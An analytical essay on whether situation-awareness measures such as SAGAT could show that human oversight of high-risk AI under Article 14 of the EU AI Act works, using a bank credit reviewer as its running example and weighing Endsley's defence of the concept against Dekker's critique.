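# Whether measures of operator awareness can ground requirements for human oversight of AI

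## What oversight rules ask of the overseer, and how awareness is measured

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to monitor an AI system in use and to correct, override or stop it. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, meaning those in the categories subject to the Act's strictest product requirements. The Act also lists what the person assigned, the overseer, must be in a position to understand, notice and do. Part of that list resembles situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around her and what will probably happen next. Psychologists have tried to measure situation awareness since the 1980s in pilots, air traffic controllers and power plant operators, and they have argued for about as long over whether their scores capture anything real. A regulator or company might well use such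 a score as evidence that oversight works, but that evidence would be only as good as the score.

The oversight rules cover, for example, the work of a bank employee who reviews an AI system's recommendations on credit applications. For each application, she sees the applicant's file, the system's score and a recommendation to approve or decline, which she can accept or overrule. The rules cover this work because Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes credit scoring, as the compliance vendor Secure Privacy notes in a guide for companies.

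### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 contains the main rules on human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Most of the article concerns the product. Providers, the bodies that develop an AI system or place it on the market, must design a high-risk system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider can build them into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the body that uses the system, to put in place.

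Paragraph 4 turns to the overseer. The provider must supply the system in such a way that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do the following:

- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation, with a view to detecting and addressing "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". For the credit reviewer, the first half might mean knowing that the system does badly on self-employed applicants. The second half might mean noticing, one Tuesday morning, that it has started to recommend declining nearly everyone.
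- (b) Remain aware of the possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The point applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for human decisions, and the credit system is one of those.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools available. The reviewer has to know whether a score of 62 is a probability of repayment, a rank among applicants or something else.
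- (d) Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The items on this list differ in kind, and a test that suits one may be useless for another. The reviewer can learn the system's limits in a training course and still know them a month later. Monitoring concerns the system's current behaviour, and what she knows about that may be wrong within an hour. Automation bias concerns how she responds to recommendations. Interpretation is a skill she exercises case by case. Points (d) and (e) give her powers, which she has or lacks regardless of her mental state. The word "aware" occurs once in the list, in point (b), where it refers to the overseer's own tendency, while the state of the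 system comes under "monitor".

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in policing and border control. The Act does not require a second reviewer for credit decisions, so one person may provide all the oversight.

### The deployer's part, and the dates

How well the reviewer does the job depends heavily on her employer, whose duties are in a separate article. Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign human oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It sets no test of competence and no minimum score. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures the provider has identified.

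Deployers must monitor a high-risk system on the basis of its instructions for use, but Article 26(5) treats financial institutions as having met that duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law. As worded, this exception covers only the monitoring duty, not the duty to assign competent overseers. Financial institutions must also keep the system's automatic logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. These logs can show what the system recommended, but Article 26 does not require any record of what the reviewer understood at the time.

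These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Annex III categories, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as AI components of regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, lawmakers split the Omnibus off from a larger package and fast-tracked it so that the new deadlines would take effect before that date. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and guidance, and national authorities that had not yet been set up.

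The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but three of its other changes matter here. Article 4, the Act's general rule on AI literacy, now requires providers and deployers to support the development of their staff's literacy, but expressly does not require them to guarantee any specific level in any individual. This is relevant to any proposal for a minimum level of knowledge for overseers, because the legislature has just declined to set one on the related question of staff literacy. Article 96 now provides for Commission guidelines on Article 26 as well as on Articles 8 to 15, so official advice on both oversight articles should follow. Under Article 111, a system that was already on the market before the relevant date falls under the new duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The preamble extends this rule to later units of the same type and model.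 A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 14 for years.

### Situation awareness

Most of the field uses human factors researcher Mica Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which the systematic review *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* quotes in full. The definition has three levels. At level 1, a person perceives the elements of her environment "within a volume of time and space". At level 2, she comprehends what they mean. At level 3, she projects their status in the near future. A pilot reaches level 1 by reading the altimeter, level 2 by realising that the aircraft is too low for the terrain, and level 3 by foreseeing the ridge two minutes ahead.

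At level 1, the credit reviewer notices that the income field is blank in several files. At level 2, she realises that the payroll database feed has failed and that the system is treating the blanks as zero income. At level 3, she expects the system to recommend declining most of the forty applications still in the queue.

Endsley defines situation awareness as a state of knowledge. The process of acquiring that knowledge (scanning, checking, asking a colleague) is usually called situation assessment. Researchers who use her definition measure what a person has in mind at a given moment, regardless of how the person arrived at it.

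An operator's awareness also depends on what the system shows her. In his commentary in *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995), a collection of conference papers, Charles Billings used Richard Pew's distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness is a perfect match between the operator's picture and the real situation. Attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could manage with the information available, and actual awareness is what fallible people have. Billings argued that when expert operators consistently fall short of what is attainable, the fault lies in how the system presents and integrates information or in how the operators were trained. When attainable awareness falls well short of the ideal in complex systems, the usual reason is that nobody made the information available, sometimes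 because the designer never thought the operator would need it.

This distinction is useful for the bank. If the reviewer's screen displays a missing income figure as a plain zero, she can't tell that the feed has failed, however attentive she is. A low score on that question would then be evidence about the screen. Because you can't tell from the score alone whether the screen or the reviewer fell short, someone has to work out separately what she could have known from the screen.

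### Four families of measure

Researchers have tried to score awareness in four main ways.

Probes are factual questions about the situation, and the researcher checks the answers against the truth. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* describes their two forms. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT, the researcher pauses a simulation to ask the questions. In the Situation Present Assessment Method, the researcher asks them while the operator is working. The second form suits tasks that can't be paused, but it adds to the operator's workload.

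In self-ratings, operators rate how aware they were. The best-known questionnaire is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique. Self-ratings are cheap and need no simulator, but a person who missed something generally does not know she missed it. John Flach, one of the sceptics at the 1995 conference, nonetheless warned against dismissing them. He cited work by Howard in which self-reports were often more valid than the behavioural measures that researchers instinctively trust more.

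Observer ratings rely on an expert who watches the operator and scores visible behaviour. These ratings and SAGAT are the most common instruments in health care, according to *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers*. Experienced aviators interviewed by Carolyn Prince and her colleagues at the US Navy's training systems centre believed they could judge awareness informally. They said that a novice who has lost track of the situation shows wide eyes and stares at a single instrument, while a veteran shows subtler signs, often changes in patterns of talk. But the amount of talk can be misleading. In one cockpit study that Prince and her colleagues describe, R. C. Thornton found that crews who made more remarks about the situation also made more errors, perhaps because weak crews had more mistakes to talk through and correct.

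Physiological signals include eye movements, heart activity and brain activity. Eye tracking is the most promising of these for a desk job, and there is some evidence that eye fixations predict SAGAT scores. It would show whether the reviewer ever looked at the income field, but not whether she understood what a zero there meant.

The 1995 volume also has a section on performance-based techniques, which, unlike the other four, infer awareness from how well people do the task. That inference can be wrong, because a person can do well by luck or badly despite understanding the situation perfectly.

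No single family of awareness measures has become the standard. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) report in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that maintaining or improving situation awareness is a common requirement in US operational testing, where military equipment is tried out in realistic conditions. Yet testers have no standard method or metric for it, and its treatment varies between programmes, sometimes for the worse. The AI Act's oversight duty also mentions awareness, and may well lead every company to measure it differently.

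### One SAGAT freeze

SAGAT is the most widely used of the probes and the obvious candidate for anyone who wants an objective score.

Preparation takes much of the effort. In goal-directed task analysis, experts list the goals of the job and work out what the operator has to perceive, understand and anticipate for each one. *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?* used this method to write questions at all three levels of awareness for intensive care staff, 13 for one simulated case and 26 for another. Each question should concern something that matters to the operator's awareness, and it needs an answer that is plainly right or wrong.

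Researchers then start the simulation and later pause it to ask questions. In the driving study *Cognitive States Matter*, the pauses come at random times so that participants can't prepare for them, and the display goes blank so they can't look up the answers. For air traffic controllers, the guide *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)* prescribes the same first query at every pause, asking the controller to mark on an empty map of the sector the position of every aircraft in and immediately around it. The researchers compare the map with the simulation computer's record of that moment. That record can't be used to check answers about the future, so an experienced observer has to judge what someone with perfect knowledge of the situation would have said. The simulation resumes after the last answer.

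In a freeze at the credit desk, the bank might load sixty past applications into a copy of the reviewer's workstation and, without telling her, remove the income data from some of them. After the twenty-third application, the screen goes blank and a short form appears. The level 1 questions include what the system recommended for the last applicant and how many of the last ten files had an empty field. The bank checks her answers to these against the workstation's log. A level 2 question is whether the recent run of declines is due to the applicants or to the data. A level 3 question is which kinds of applicant in the queue the system will score too low if nothing changes, and a senior credit officer has to supply the reference answer. She gets six of the nine questions right, the screen comes back, and she continues until the next freeze.

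Something close to this already exists for office work. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* reports a military exercise in which a questionnaire popped up on each staff member's monitor twice a day, and the exercise continued once they had submitted their answers. To write the questions, the researchers had to know in advance what would be happening. A bank can know that for a simulated queue, but hardly for an ordinary working day.

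Practice is looser than the textbook procedure. Endsley recommends random freezes throughout the simulation, but the pop-up quizzes came at predetermined times, as did the six freezes in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness in a flight simulator*. Participants in that study turned to the right, away from the displays, to answer 38 questions on paper. The researchers counted correct answers and ignored response times. *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, a review, mentions a study in which all the questions came after the simulation had ended, when participants would be answering partly from hindsight. A SAGAT score of 80 per cent therefore means little unless the reader knows who chose the questions, when the freezes came and how hard the scenario was.

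In an experiment by Prince, Eduardo Salas and Renee Stout, also in the volume that Garland and Endsley edited, 82 newly trained pilots flew in pairs on a table-top simulator. The trip took less than half an hour, with some traffic and a threat of thunderstorms but no emergency. The researchers stopped each flight three times, blanked the instruments and gave the pilots two minutes to answer questions individually on paper. Every crew landed safely, but the scores on the questions ranged from 81 to 192.

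That result can be read either way. The probes detected large differences between crews that did not show in the landings. These differences seem to have been real, since the highest-scoring crews had planned in more detail for bad weather and were more likely to correct each other in flight. But crews with very poor scores landed just as safely as the best. The flight was probably too easy to show whether awareness affects safety, because not knowing something never had consequences. The bank would have a similar problem, since on most days the system's recommendations are fine and an inattentive reviewer does no visible harm.

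The freeze may also alter what it is supposed to measure. A reviewer who has just answered a question about empty income fields, for example, may keep checking the income field for the rest of the afternoon. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) reported two studies of validity and intrusiveness and concluded that the interruptions were not intrusive. Flach was more wary. He argued that every measurement in psychology adds variation about as large as the thing under study, and that the only remedy is to use several different measures and see whether they agree.

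### How far the measures reach

Awareness measures were built for monitoring, the second half of point (a), and they fit it well. Endsley's three levels of awareness cover what the system is doing, whether that is normal, and where it is heading. An assessor can use probes to ask the operator about each.

Awareness measures partly cover point (c). Level 2 awareness, or comprehension, overlaps with correct interpretation, and a question asked while the simulation is frozen can check whether the reviewer read a particular score correctly. But such questions cover only a few outputs, and a worked exercise on paper could test the same skill just as well without a simulator.

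In Endsley's model, knowledge of how a system works and where it fails contributes to a person's awareness of the moment but is not part of it. The bank can therefore check the first half of point (a) with an ordinary written test, which takes less effort than a freeze.

Point (b) is harder to measure. SAGAT works because an operator's answers can be checked against the simulator, but the simulator has no data on whether a reviewer tends to defer to the machine. Asking her produces a self-rating, with the usual weakness. Asking her to define automation bias doesn't help either, because she might define it correctly and still approve recommendations without reading them. Her tendency to over-rely shows in what she does when the system is wrong, which a probe about the state of the queue does not capture. So the one point in Article 14(4) that uses the word "aware" is among those that awareness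 measures are least suited to assess. What being "enabled" to remain aware requires is a separate legal question.

Awareness measures cannot assess points (d) and (e), because a reviewer can have excellent awareness and still have no authority to override or stop the system. To find out whether the reviewer can do either, an inspector would look at the interface and the bank's internal rules, and would probably ask what happened to the last person who often overruled the system.

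### The dispute over validity

Critics have attacked the concept of situation awareness as well as the instruments. One complaint concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. SAGAT may measure a mixture of attention, memory and expertise, all of which psychologists could measure before the concept existed, and Flach feared that the field was merely adding "yet another box" to its diagrams of the mind. Billings told the conference that "you cannot measure or quantify an abstraction", although he accepted that researchers could study what operators know and how they come to know it. A related complaint is circularity. An investigator infers from a pilot's error that he lost awareness, and then explains the error by the loss of awareness. Defenders reply that a probe score is recorded before any error occurs and could turn out to predict nothing,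 so the concept is testable rather than a mere label. Reviewers of the evidence disagree about the score's predictive validity, the degree to which it forecasts later performance. Most sceptics would grant that operators sometimes know what is going on and sometimes do not, but they doubt that a single awareness score adds anything to a description of what the operator saw, remembered and had learned.

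Human factors researchers have had this dispute for three decades, but it does little harm to much of their work. An engineer can use SAGAT to compare how well two cockpit displays inform pilots even if it is partly a memory test, because the test is the same for both displays. The score would matter more under oversight rules, because it would describe one person in one job and have legal consequences.

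Those consequences fall into two groups, the first of which concerns certification. Suppose the bank gives its reviewers a SAGAT-style test every year and shows the supervisory authority an average score of 85 per cent. Would that be evidence that human oversight of the credit system works, meaning that the reviewers would catch a failed income feed before it harmed applicants?

The other is blame. Suppose the feed fails, several hundred people are wrongly refused loans, and the file shows that the reviewer on duty had passed her test in March. The bank could argue that the failure was hers, because it had supplied a competent and demonstrably aware overseer. It could also blame her if she had scored badly. It is therefore unclear whether the score would improve oversight at all or mainly determine in advance who answers for the system's mistakes.

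## The case for basing oversight requirements on measured awareness

The case for accepting an awareness score as evidence of oversight rests mainly on Endsley's work and on a 2008 article by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, three researchers who study how people work with automation. They were writing about pilots and other operators of complex systems, years before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, so applying their views to oversight rules extends them. The extended argument has four steps:

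1. An overseer cannot correct a fault that she has not noticed or whose meaning she has not understood.
2. An assessor can find out what she has noticed and understood by asking her and comparing her answers with the facts.
3. Her score rises or falls with the display, the automation and her training, all of which the provider or the deployer controls.
4. A regulator can therefore demand evidence of awareness before a failure occurs.

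### Awareness as a precondition

The credit reviewer may have the power to override or stop the system, but she will not use it if she mistakes a failed data feed for a run of poor applicants. The bank can limit the harm without relying on her to notice anything, for instance by sending every tenth declined application to a second person. Such checks are useful, but a regulator cannot learn from them whether the reviewer's own oversight works.

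However, noticing a failure does not ensure that the reviewer will act on it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, strongly endorsed the usefulness of the concept but distinguished awareness from decision, choice and action. The reviewer may know that the feed has failed and still accept the recommendations, because her manager counts files per hour.

This makes a low score more informative than a high one. If the bank's trained reviewers can't tell that income data are missing, oversight of that fault isn't working, whether the cause is the screen, the training or the pace of work. If they can tell, one precondition is met, but others may not be. Similarly, licensing authorities turn away people who can't see well enough to read a number plate, but they don't assume that everyone who can read one drives well.

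Supporters can also point out that the bank's logs are a poor substitute for asking reviewers questions. Suppose two reviewers each accept 200 recommendations on a day when the system makes no mistakes. One checks every file, and the other clicks "accept" without paying attention. Their logs would look the same, except perhaps for the timings. A few questions about the files that day would probably show which reviewer had checked them, before the other's inattention harmed any applicant.

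### Whether there is anything to measure

A regulator can use this precondition only if someone can measure it. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker and his co-authors had called situation awareness a folk model without scientific standing, and Parasuraman and colleagues wrote their article in reply. They defended situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, citing a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that researchers can define procedures for measuring each concept, using behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, and can supplement these measures with computer models.

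They also argued that awareness is distinct from performance. If it were not, an awareness test would add nothing to a count of mistakes. In the experiment by Prince, Salas and Stout, low-scoring pilots landed safely, which fits this distinction. But their landings could also mean that some of what the questions measured had no bearing on the flight.

Critics also complained that no observation could prove the concept wrong. Parasuraman and colleagues replied that falsifiability applies to predictions that use a concept, not to the concept itself, because a concept such as workload is not a statement of fact. For example, a prediction that reviewers will notice more missing data on a new screen than on the old one could prove false. On this view, a theory in the field is worth keeping if it predicts performance and gives designers recommendations they can test.

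The bank already uses credit scores because people with higher scores repay more often. Nobody there supposes that a score of 62 corresponds to a quantity inside the applicant. A regulator could likewise accept an awareness score as a predictor, without having to settle what awareness is.

But a score defended in this way has no meaning apart from the procedure that produced it and the outcomes it predicts. Two banks that write different questions have different measures, even if both call the result situation awareness. A rule that only required "adequate situation awareness" would therefore let each bank choose an easy test. The rule would have to specify the procedure, and someone would have to show that scores from that procedure predict how well reviewers oversee credit decisions in particular.

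Endsley makes the bolder claim that awareness is a real state of the operator's knowledge. In 2015 she published a five-page reply to Dekker, which her consulting firm, SA Technologies, lists under the title *Situation awareness: Operationally necessary and scientifically grounded*. Her side has to establish both claims in that title, because operators may need awareness even if nobody can measure it well.

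Endsley's longer article of the same year, *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, reviews the criticisms of her model and attributes them to misreadings of it. She traces the concept to pilots who struggled to keep up with fast-changing information from new sensors and displays. She also insists that only people can have awareness, so data in a report or on a display do not count.

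That last point would prevent the bank from complying simply by logging the failed feed or showing a small warning in the corner of the screen. Either would give the reviewer a chance to become aware of the failure, but wouldn't show that she did. If oversight depends on what a person knows, as Endsley's account implies, then somebody has to ask the person what they know.

### Eight questions for the credit reviewer

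The second step of the argument is easiest to judge with actual questions. A goal-directed task analysis for the credit reviewer would start from her overall goal, which might be to lend to applicants who meet the bank's criteria and to decline the others for sound reasons. To reach it, she has to make several decisions:

- whether the data in the file are good enough to rely on
- whether the recommendation suits this particular applicant
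- whether the system treats different kinds of applicant fairly
- whether the system is behaving normally or needs stopping.

For the first decision, for example, she needs to know three things, each of which can be turned into a question: which fields are empty, what the system does with an empty field, and what will happen to later files if the fault persists.

The test uses the same simulated queue as before. The bank still has the income figures that it removed, so it can run the system again with complete data and see what would have changed. A set of eight questions might look like this:

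| Level | Question at the freeze | Fact that settles the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which input was missing from the last file? | The bank's record of what it removed |
| 1 | How many of the last ten applicants did the system recommend declining? | The system's log |
| 1 | Was the last applicant salaried, self-employed or retired? | The application form |
| 2 | Did the missing input change the last recommendation? | A second run of the same file with the missing figure restored |
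| 2 | Does the provider warn of lower accuracy for applicants like the last one? | The provider's instructions for use |
| 2 | What mainly explains the recent declines: the applicants, the data or a new lending policy? | A second run of the recent files with complete data |
| 3 | If the fault continues, how many of the next ten applicants will the system recommend declining? | A run of the next ten files with the fault still present |
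| 2 | Is the system ranking self-employed applicants unfairly? | No agreed fact |

The level 1 questions are easy to score because the bank removed the income figure itself and knows which input was missing. The question is fair only if the screen distinguishes a missing figure from a zero. An analyst who writes the question will probably check that first, and may find a fault in the screen before testing anyone.

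The level 2 questions on the missing input and the recent declines need more preparation, but the second run gives them definite answers too. If the system recommended declining eight of the last ten applicants, but recommends declining only two of them once the bank restores their income, then the missing income data caused most of the declines. In this respect the credit desk is easier to test than a control tower, because nobody can rerun a morning's air traffic with one fact changed.

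Wickens singled out level 3 awareness as important and difficult, and the seventh question shows some of the difficulty. The bank can compute the right answer by running the system on the next ten files, but the reviewer has not seen those files and can only estimate. If she estimates that the system will decline eight and it would decline nine, she has plainly understood the situation. The bank therefore has to decide how large an error to accept, and accepting larger errors raises everyone's score.

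The last question can't be repaired in this way. Suppose 100 salaried and 100 self-employed people apply for loans, 80 of the salaried and 60 of the self-employed would repay, and the system recommends approving exactly those 140. Its approval rate is 80 per cent for salaried applicants and 60 per cent for self-employed ones. The ranking is unfair if fairness means equal approval rates, but fair if it means that everyone who would repay has the same chance of a loan, because that chance is 100 per cent in both groups. Nobody can tell from the log which definition is right, even though it contains all the recommendations. In real lending the facts are also incomplete, because the bank seldom learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

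The bank could instead ask a question that has an answer, such as what the approval rate was for the last twenty self-employed applicants, but that would test whether the reviewer had kept count. Or it could adopt an official definition of fairness and ask whether the system meets it. A reviewer who thought the definition was wrong would then lose a mark for saying so, even though she may be the kind of reviewer the bank needs.

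A supporter of awareness measures can reasonably reply that one reviewer sees too few files to judge fairness anyway, and that a statistical audit of thousands of decisions would do it better. That seems right, and it doesn't affect the other seven questions. But the score then covers only the parts of oversight where someone knows the correct answers. If a bank dropped the eighth question and averaged the rest, its score would cover missing data and unusual runs of declines but not unfair treatment of applicants, which is among the main reasons for overseeing a credit system.

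### Whether scores respond to changes

A test whose questions have definite answers may still be useless if everyone gets the same score under all conditions. The main evidence against this concern is Endsley's *A systematic review and meta-analysis of direct, objective measures of SA* (2021), which covers 243 studies and compares SAGAT with the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which operators answer questions while they work.

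The analysis reports each measure's sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which it detected the difference that researchers expected between conditions. The conditions might be two displays, two levels of automation, or operators with and without special training. SAGAT detected the expected difference in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 studies that used it as intended. The corresponding figure for SPAM was 64 per cent.

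SAGAT's sensitivity in the other 88 studies works out at roughly 80 per cent. The loose practice common in this field therefore seems to make SAGAT less sensitive, which is a further reason for a rule to prescribe the procedure in detail. But Endsley, who devised SAGAT, also decided which studies in her analysis had used it properly, and researchers with no stake in the method might have classified them differently.

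The 94 per cent is the share of experiments in which SAGAT detected a difference between conditions, not the share of unaware operators it correctly identifies. Suppose the bank tests two versions of the reviewer's screen, with twenty people on each. The old version shows missing income as zero, and the new one marks it in red. If the group with the red marking scores higher, the experiment counts as a success for SAGAT. If the groups score the same, it counts as a failure.

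Both verdicts assume that the red marking improved awareness. Perhaps it didn't, because reviewers see so many red marks that they ignore them. SAGAT scores would then correctly show no difference, but the tally would count that as a failure. Or perhaps the marking made the empty field easier to recall during the freeze without helping reviewers understand the field's effect on the recommendation. The scores would then differ, and the tally would count that as a success even though SAGAT had measured memory. A sensitivity figure can't distinguish these cases, because nobody has an independent measure of awareness to compare with the score.

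The 94 per cent figure also leaves out false alarms. It counts how often SAGAT found a difference where researchers expected one, so a measure could score well while also finding differences where none existed. Published studies may also overstate the method's success, since journals tend to prefer experiments that find an effect. Even so, a measure that produced mostly noise would not detect expected differences so often, and the 30-point gap between SAGAT and SPAM suggests that the choice of measure matters. The third step of the argument holds up reasonably well if it claims only that SAGAT scores usually move when designers or trainers change something that ought to affect awareness.

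It holds less well for individuals. An experiment can detect a difference between two groups of twenty even if each person's score is rather unreliable, because much of the random variation averages out. The bank might be fairly confident that the red marking helps its reviewers but still not know whether a reviewer who scores 70 is less aware than one who scores 80.

Endsley found that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally well, but that SPAM is more intrusive, which fits the extra workload its questions impose. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, though another pooled analysis found a weak one.

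### What a rule could ask for

Advocates of measurement can claim an advantage in timing. An investigator who arrives after several hundred wrong refusals has to use the logs and the reviewer's memory, which hindsight will have coloured, to work out what she knew. A probe records her answer before she knows that anything has gone wrong, while the bank can still act on it.

Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, make a related argument about military testing. They expect awareness to become both harder and more important to measure as systems gain more automation and AI. They therefore want testers to establish standards now, at the present level of complexity, for measuring an individual operator's awareness.

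For the credit system, such a standard might require the bank or the provider to submit the task analysis, the questions and their answers, the timing of the freezes, and the results for each question. Separate results matter because a reviewer can have a high average and still miss the fault that oversight is supposed to catch. A reviewer who answers six of the seven scorable questions correctly gets 86 per cent, but if the question she missed was about the empty income field, she would probably let the failed feed go on harming applicants.

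The standard would also have to record the reviewer's workload. A reviewer can often raise her awareness by working harder, for example by rereading every file, but this leaves her less time for other work. A good score at eight files an hour is weak evidence of how aware she will be on a Friday afternoon when she has to clear forty. The test therefore needs to use realistic files at a realistic pace.

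The freeze limits what any such rule could require. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, acknowledge that SAGAT's need to halt a simulation restricts its use in real settings. They tested brain signals as a substitute, recording electrical activity from 29 participants and changes in blood oxygen from 24, while the participants performed a complex task and monitored automation. Few banks will want to attach sensors to their loan staff. For now, the best-supported evidence about the reviewer would come from a simulated queue, and a regulator would have to assume that she is about as attentive in the real one.

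That assumption is easier to accept when the test compares designs. Most of Article 14 concerns design, and SAGAT has its best record in detecting differences between designs. A provider could test the old and new screens on a few dozen reviewers from several banks, publish the questions, and show that people who use the new screen notice a failed feed far more often. The result would apply only to the screen and scoring model tested, so the provider would have to repeat the test after a substantial change to either.

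## The case against locating awareness in the overseer's head

A SAGAT score compares what an operator has in mind with the facts. Endsley's supporters treat that as ordinary measurement, but some critics think the approach is mistaken however the questions are written. Sidney Dekker argues that talk of lost awareness mostly serves to blame operators for not knowing what turned out to matter. Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Neville Stanton keep the concept but deny that awareness belongs to individuals. On their account, the credit reviewer can't lose awareness of a failed data feed, because she never held that awareness alone.

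### Circular explanations

Dekker builds on a warning from Flach. In *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, Flach (1995) accepted situation awareness as the description of a phenomenon, which might prompt useful research, but not as a cause. He argued that once people treat it as an object inside the operator, it risks being "presented as the cause of itself". In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) describes this circular reasoning: an operator's loss of situation awareness is explained by complacency, and the same loss is taken as evidence that the operator was complacent.

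Both answers rest on the same evidence, the mistake itself, so the reasoning is circular without independent evidence. If the log shows that a reviewer who missed the failed feed kept each file open for four seconds, that is independent evidence of haste, because the log could have shown that she spent longer on each file.

The term "automation bias", which appears in point (b) of Article 14, could easily take the place of complacency. An investigator could write that the reviewer missed the fault because of automation bias, and then offer the missed fault as proof of the bias. This is close to what Dekker criticizes, a model by Parasuraman and Manzey that links complacency to biased attention and loss of awareness. But if the reviewer's screen showed missing incomes as zeros, the display is enough to explain why she missed the fault.

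### From a gap in knowledge to a breach of duty

Dekker thinks that "loss of situation awareness" explains nothing, even when the explanation doesn't mention complacency. In his view, the phrase describes only the difference between what the operator knew then and what the investigator knows now. The investigator can always find such a difference, because he knows how events ended and therefore which facts mattered.

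That difference can become an accusation. The investigator describes what the operator did not know as something she lost, which implies that she should have kept it. Because society expects people whose work can hurt others to stay aware of what they are doing, the loss then looks like a breach of the duty of care, and perhaps a crime. Yet nobody has shown that a competent person with the same screen and workload would have known more.

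Dekker illustrates this with an invented cross-examination. Counsel reads out the claim, from an anaesthesia article co-written by Endsley, that accurate awareness is integral to optimal performance in treating patients. The doctor in the witness box agrees. He then admits he did not know that a combination of drugs had caused his patient problems eighteen years earlier, when she lived in another state, and counsel ends the questioning there. A good defence lawyer would then ask how the doctor could have found out.

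The wording of Article 14 gives the credit reviewer some protection. It requires the provider to supply a system that enables her to monitor it, but does not require her to succeed. If she missed the failed feed because the screen hid it, her ignorance is evidence against the provider. The words "remain aware" in point (b) are the easiest to misread as a personal duty, but they too depend on "are enabled". However, the bank could create the duty Dekker fears, even though the Act does not impose it, by writing into her job description that she must maintain awareness of the system at all times.

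### How well the cases support Dekker

Dekker argues that this already happens. He says that 85 per cent of the Australian air safety investigator's 1996 reports mentioned a loss of situation awareness. He also gives three cases, some more convincing than others.

The best documented case is the crash at Lexington, Kentucky, in August 2006, when an airliner took off from the wrong runway and 49 people died. Dekker accuses the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of explaining it by complacency and lost awareness "in all their circularity". The summary of the NTSB's *Attempted Takeoff From Wrong Runway Comair Flight 5191* is more careful, giving the probable cause as the crew's failure to use the available cues and to check that they were on the right runway. It lists a "loss of positional awareness" only as a contributing factor, which the board attributed to off-topic conversation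 during the taxi. It also lists the Federal Aviation Administration's failure to require a specific clearance for every runway crossing. The conversation is evidence independent of the crash, so the explanation isn't circular. The remark about complacency came from one board member, Kathryn Higgins, quoted by the aviation news service AIN (2007).

Dekker's point about hindsight fits Lexington better. One of the findings that the FAA (2022) reproduces is that "adequate cues existed" for the crew to find the right runway. That is true, but it does not explain why two pilots missed them. But the board also considered cockpit moving maps, runway markings and air traffic control procedures.

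The second case is an inquest into the deaths of three British soldiers, killed by an American bomb in Afghanistan in 2007. Dekker, citing *The Times*, writes that the coroner found that the jet's crew had lost situational awareness and were looking at the wrong village. Other reports of the inquest focus on the ground controller. *Battlefield procedures need review, coroner tells MoD* (Sengupta, 2010) says he gave the aircraft the wrong grid references. SWNS's *Three British soldiers killed by American friendly fire* says he gave the right ones but then confirmed an incorrect read-back, because he had no headset and mortars were landing around him. Neither report mentions the aircrew's awareness. The coroner may well have used the words Dekker attributes to him, but he also conducted the kind of inquiry Dekker wants, examining the missing headset and urging that a second person back up grid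 references.

In the third case, the Crown argued that an operator had "lost situation awareness" and had therefore been criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people. Dekker does not name the case, but he adds in a column for the air safety magazine HindSight (2016) that it was Canadian. It is very probably that of Karl Lilgert, the officer in command of the bridge when the ferry *Queen of the North* hit an island and sank in 2006. A summary of the sentencing decision, *R. v. Lilgert* (2013), describes a missed course change, 12 to 14 minutes off course on autopilot and a "complete abdication of responsibility", for which he received four years in prison. It does not mention situation awareness. According to Global News' *Officer in control negligent in Queen of the North sinking*, an expert mariner testified that an officer who had lost visibility should have slowed down and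 made checks every two minutes. On these accounts, the case against Lilgert was based largely on what he failed to do, even if the prosecution called it a loss of situation awareness.

A later Canadian case supports Dekker's argument better than any of his own cases. In *R v. White* (2021), the master of a lobster boat had set a straight course on autopilot in good visibility. He was copying out logbooks and looking up every thirty seconds or so when he struck another boat, and two deckhands died. According to a summary of the judgment, the court treated maintaining situational awareness as part of the standard of conduct. It acquitted him of criminal negligence because he had kept glancing at the horizon and so had not entirely abandoned that obligation. It convicted him of dangerous operation causing death because copying the logbooks had kept him from maintaining awareness.

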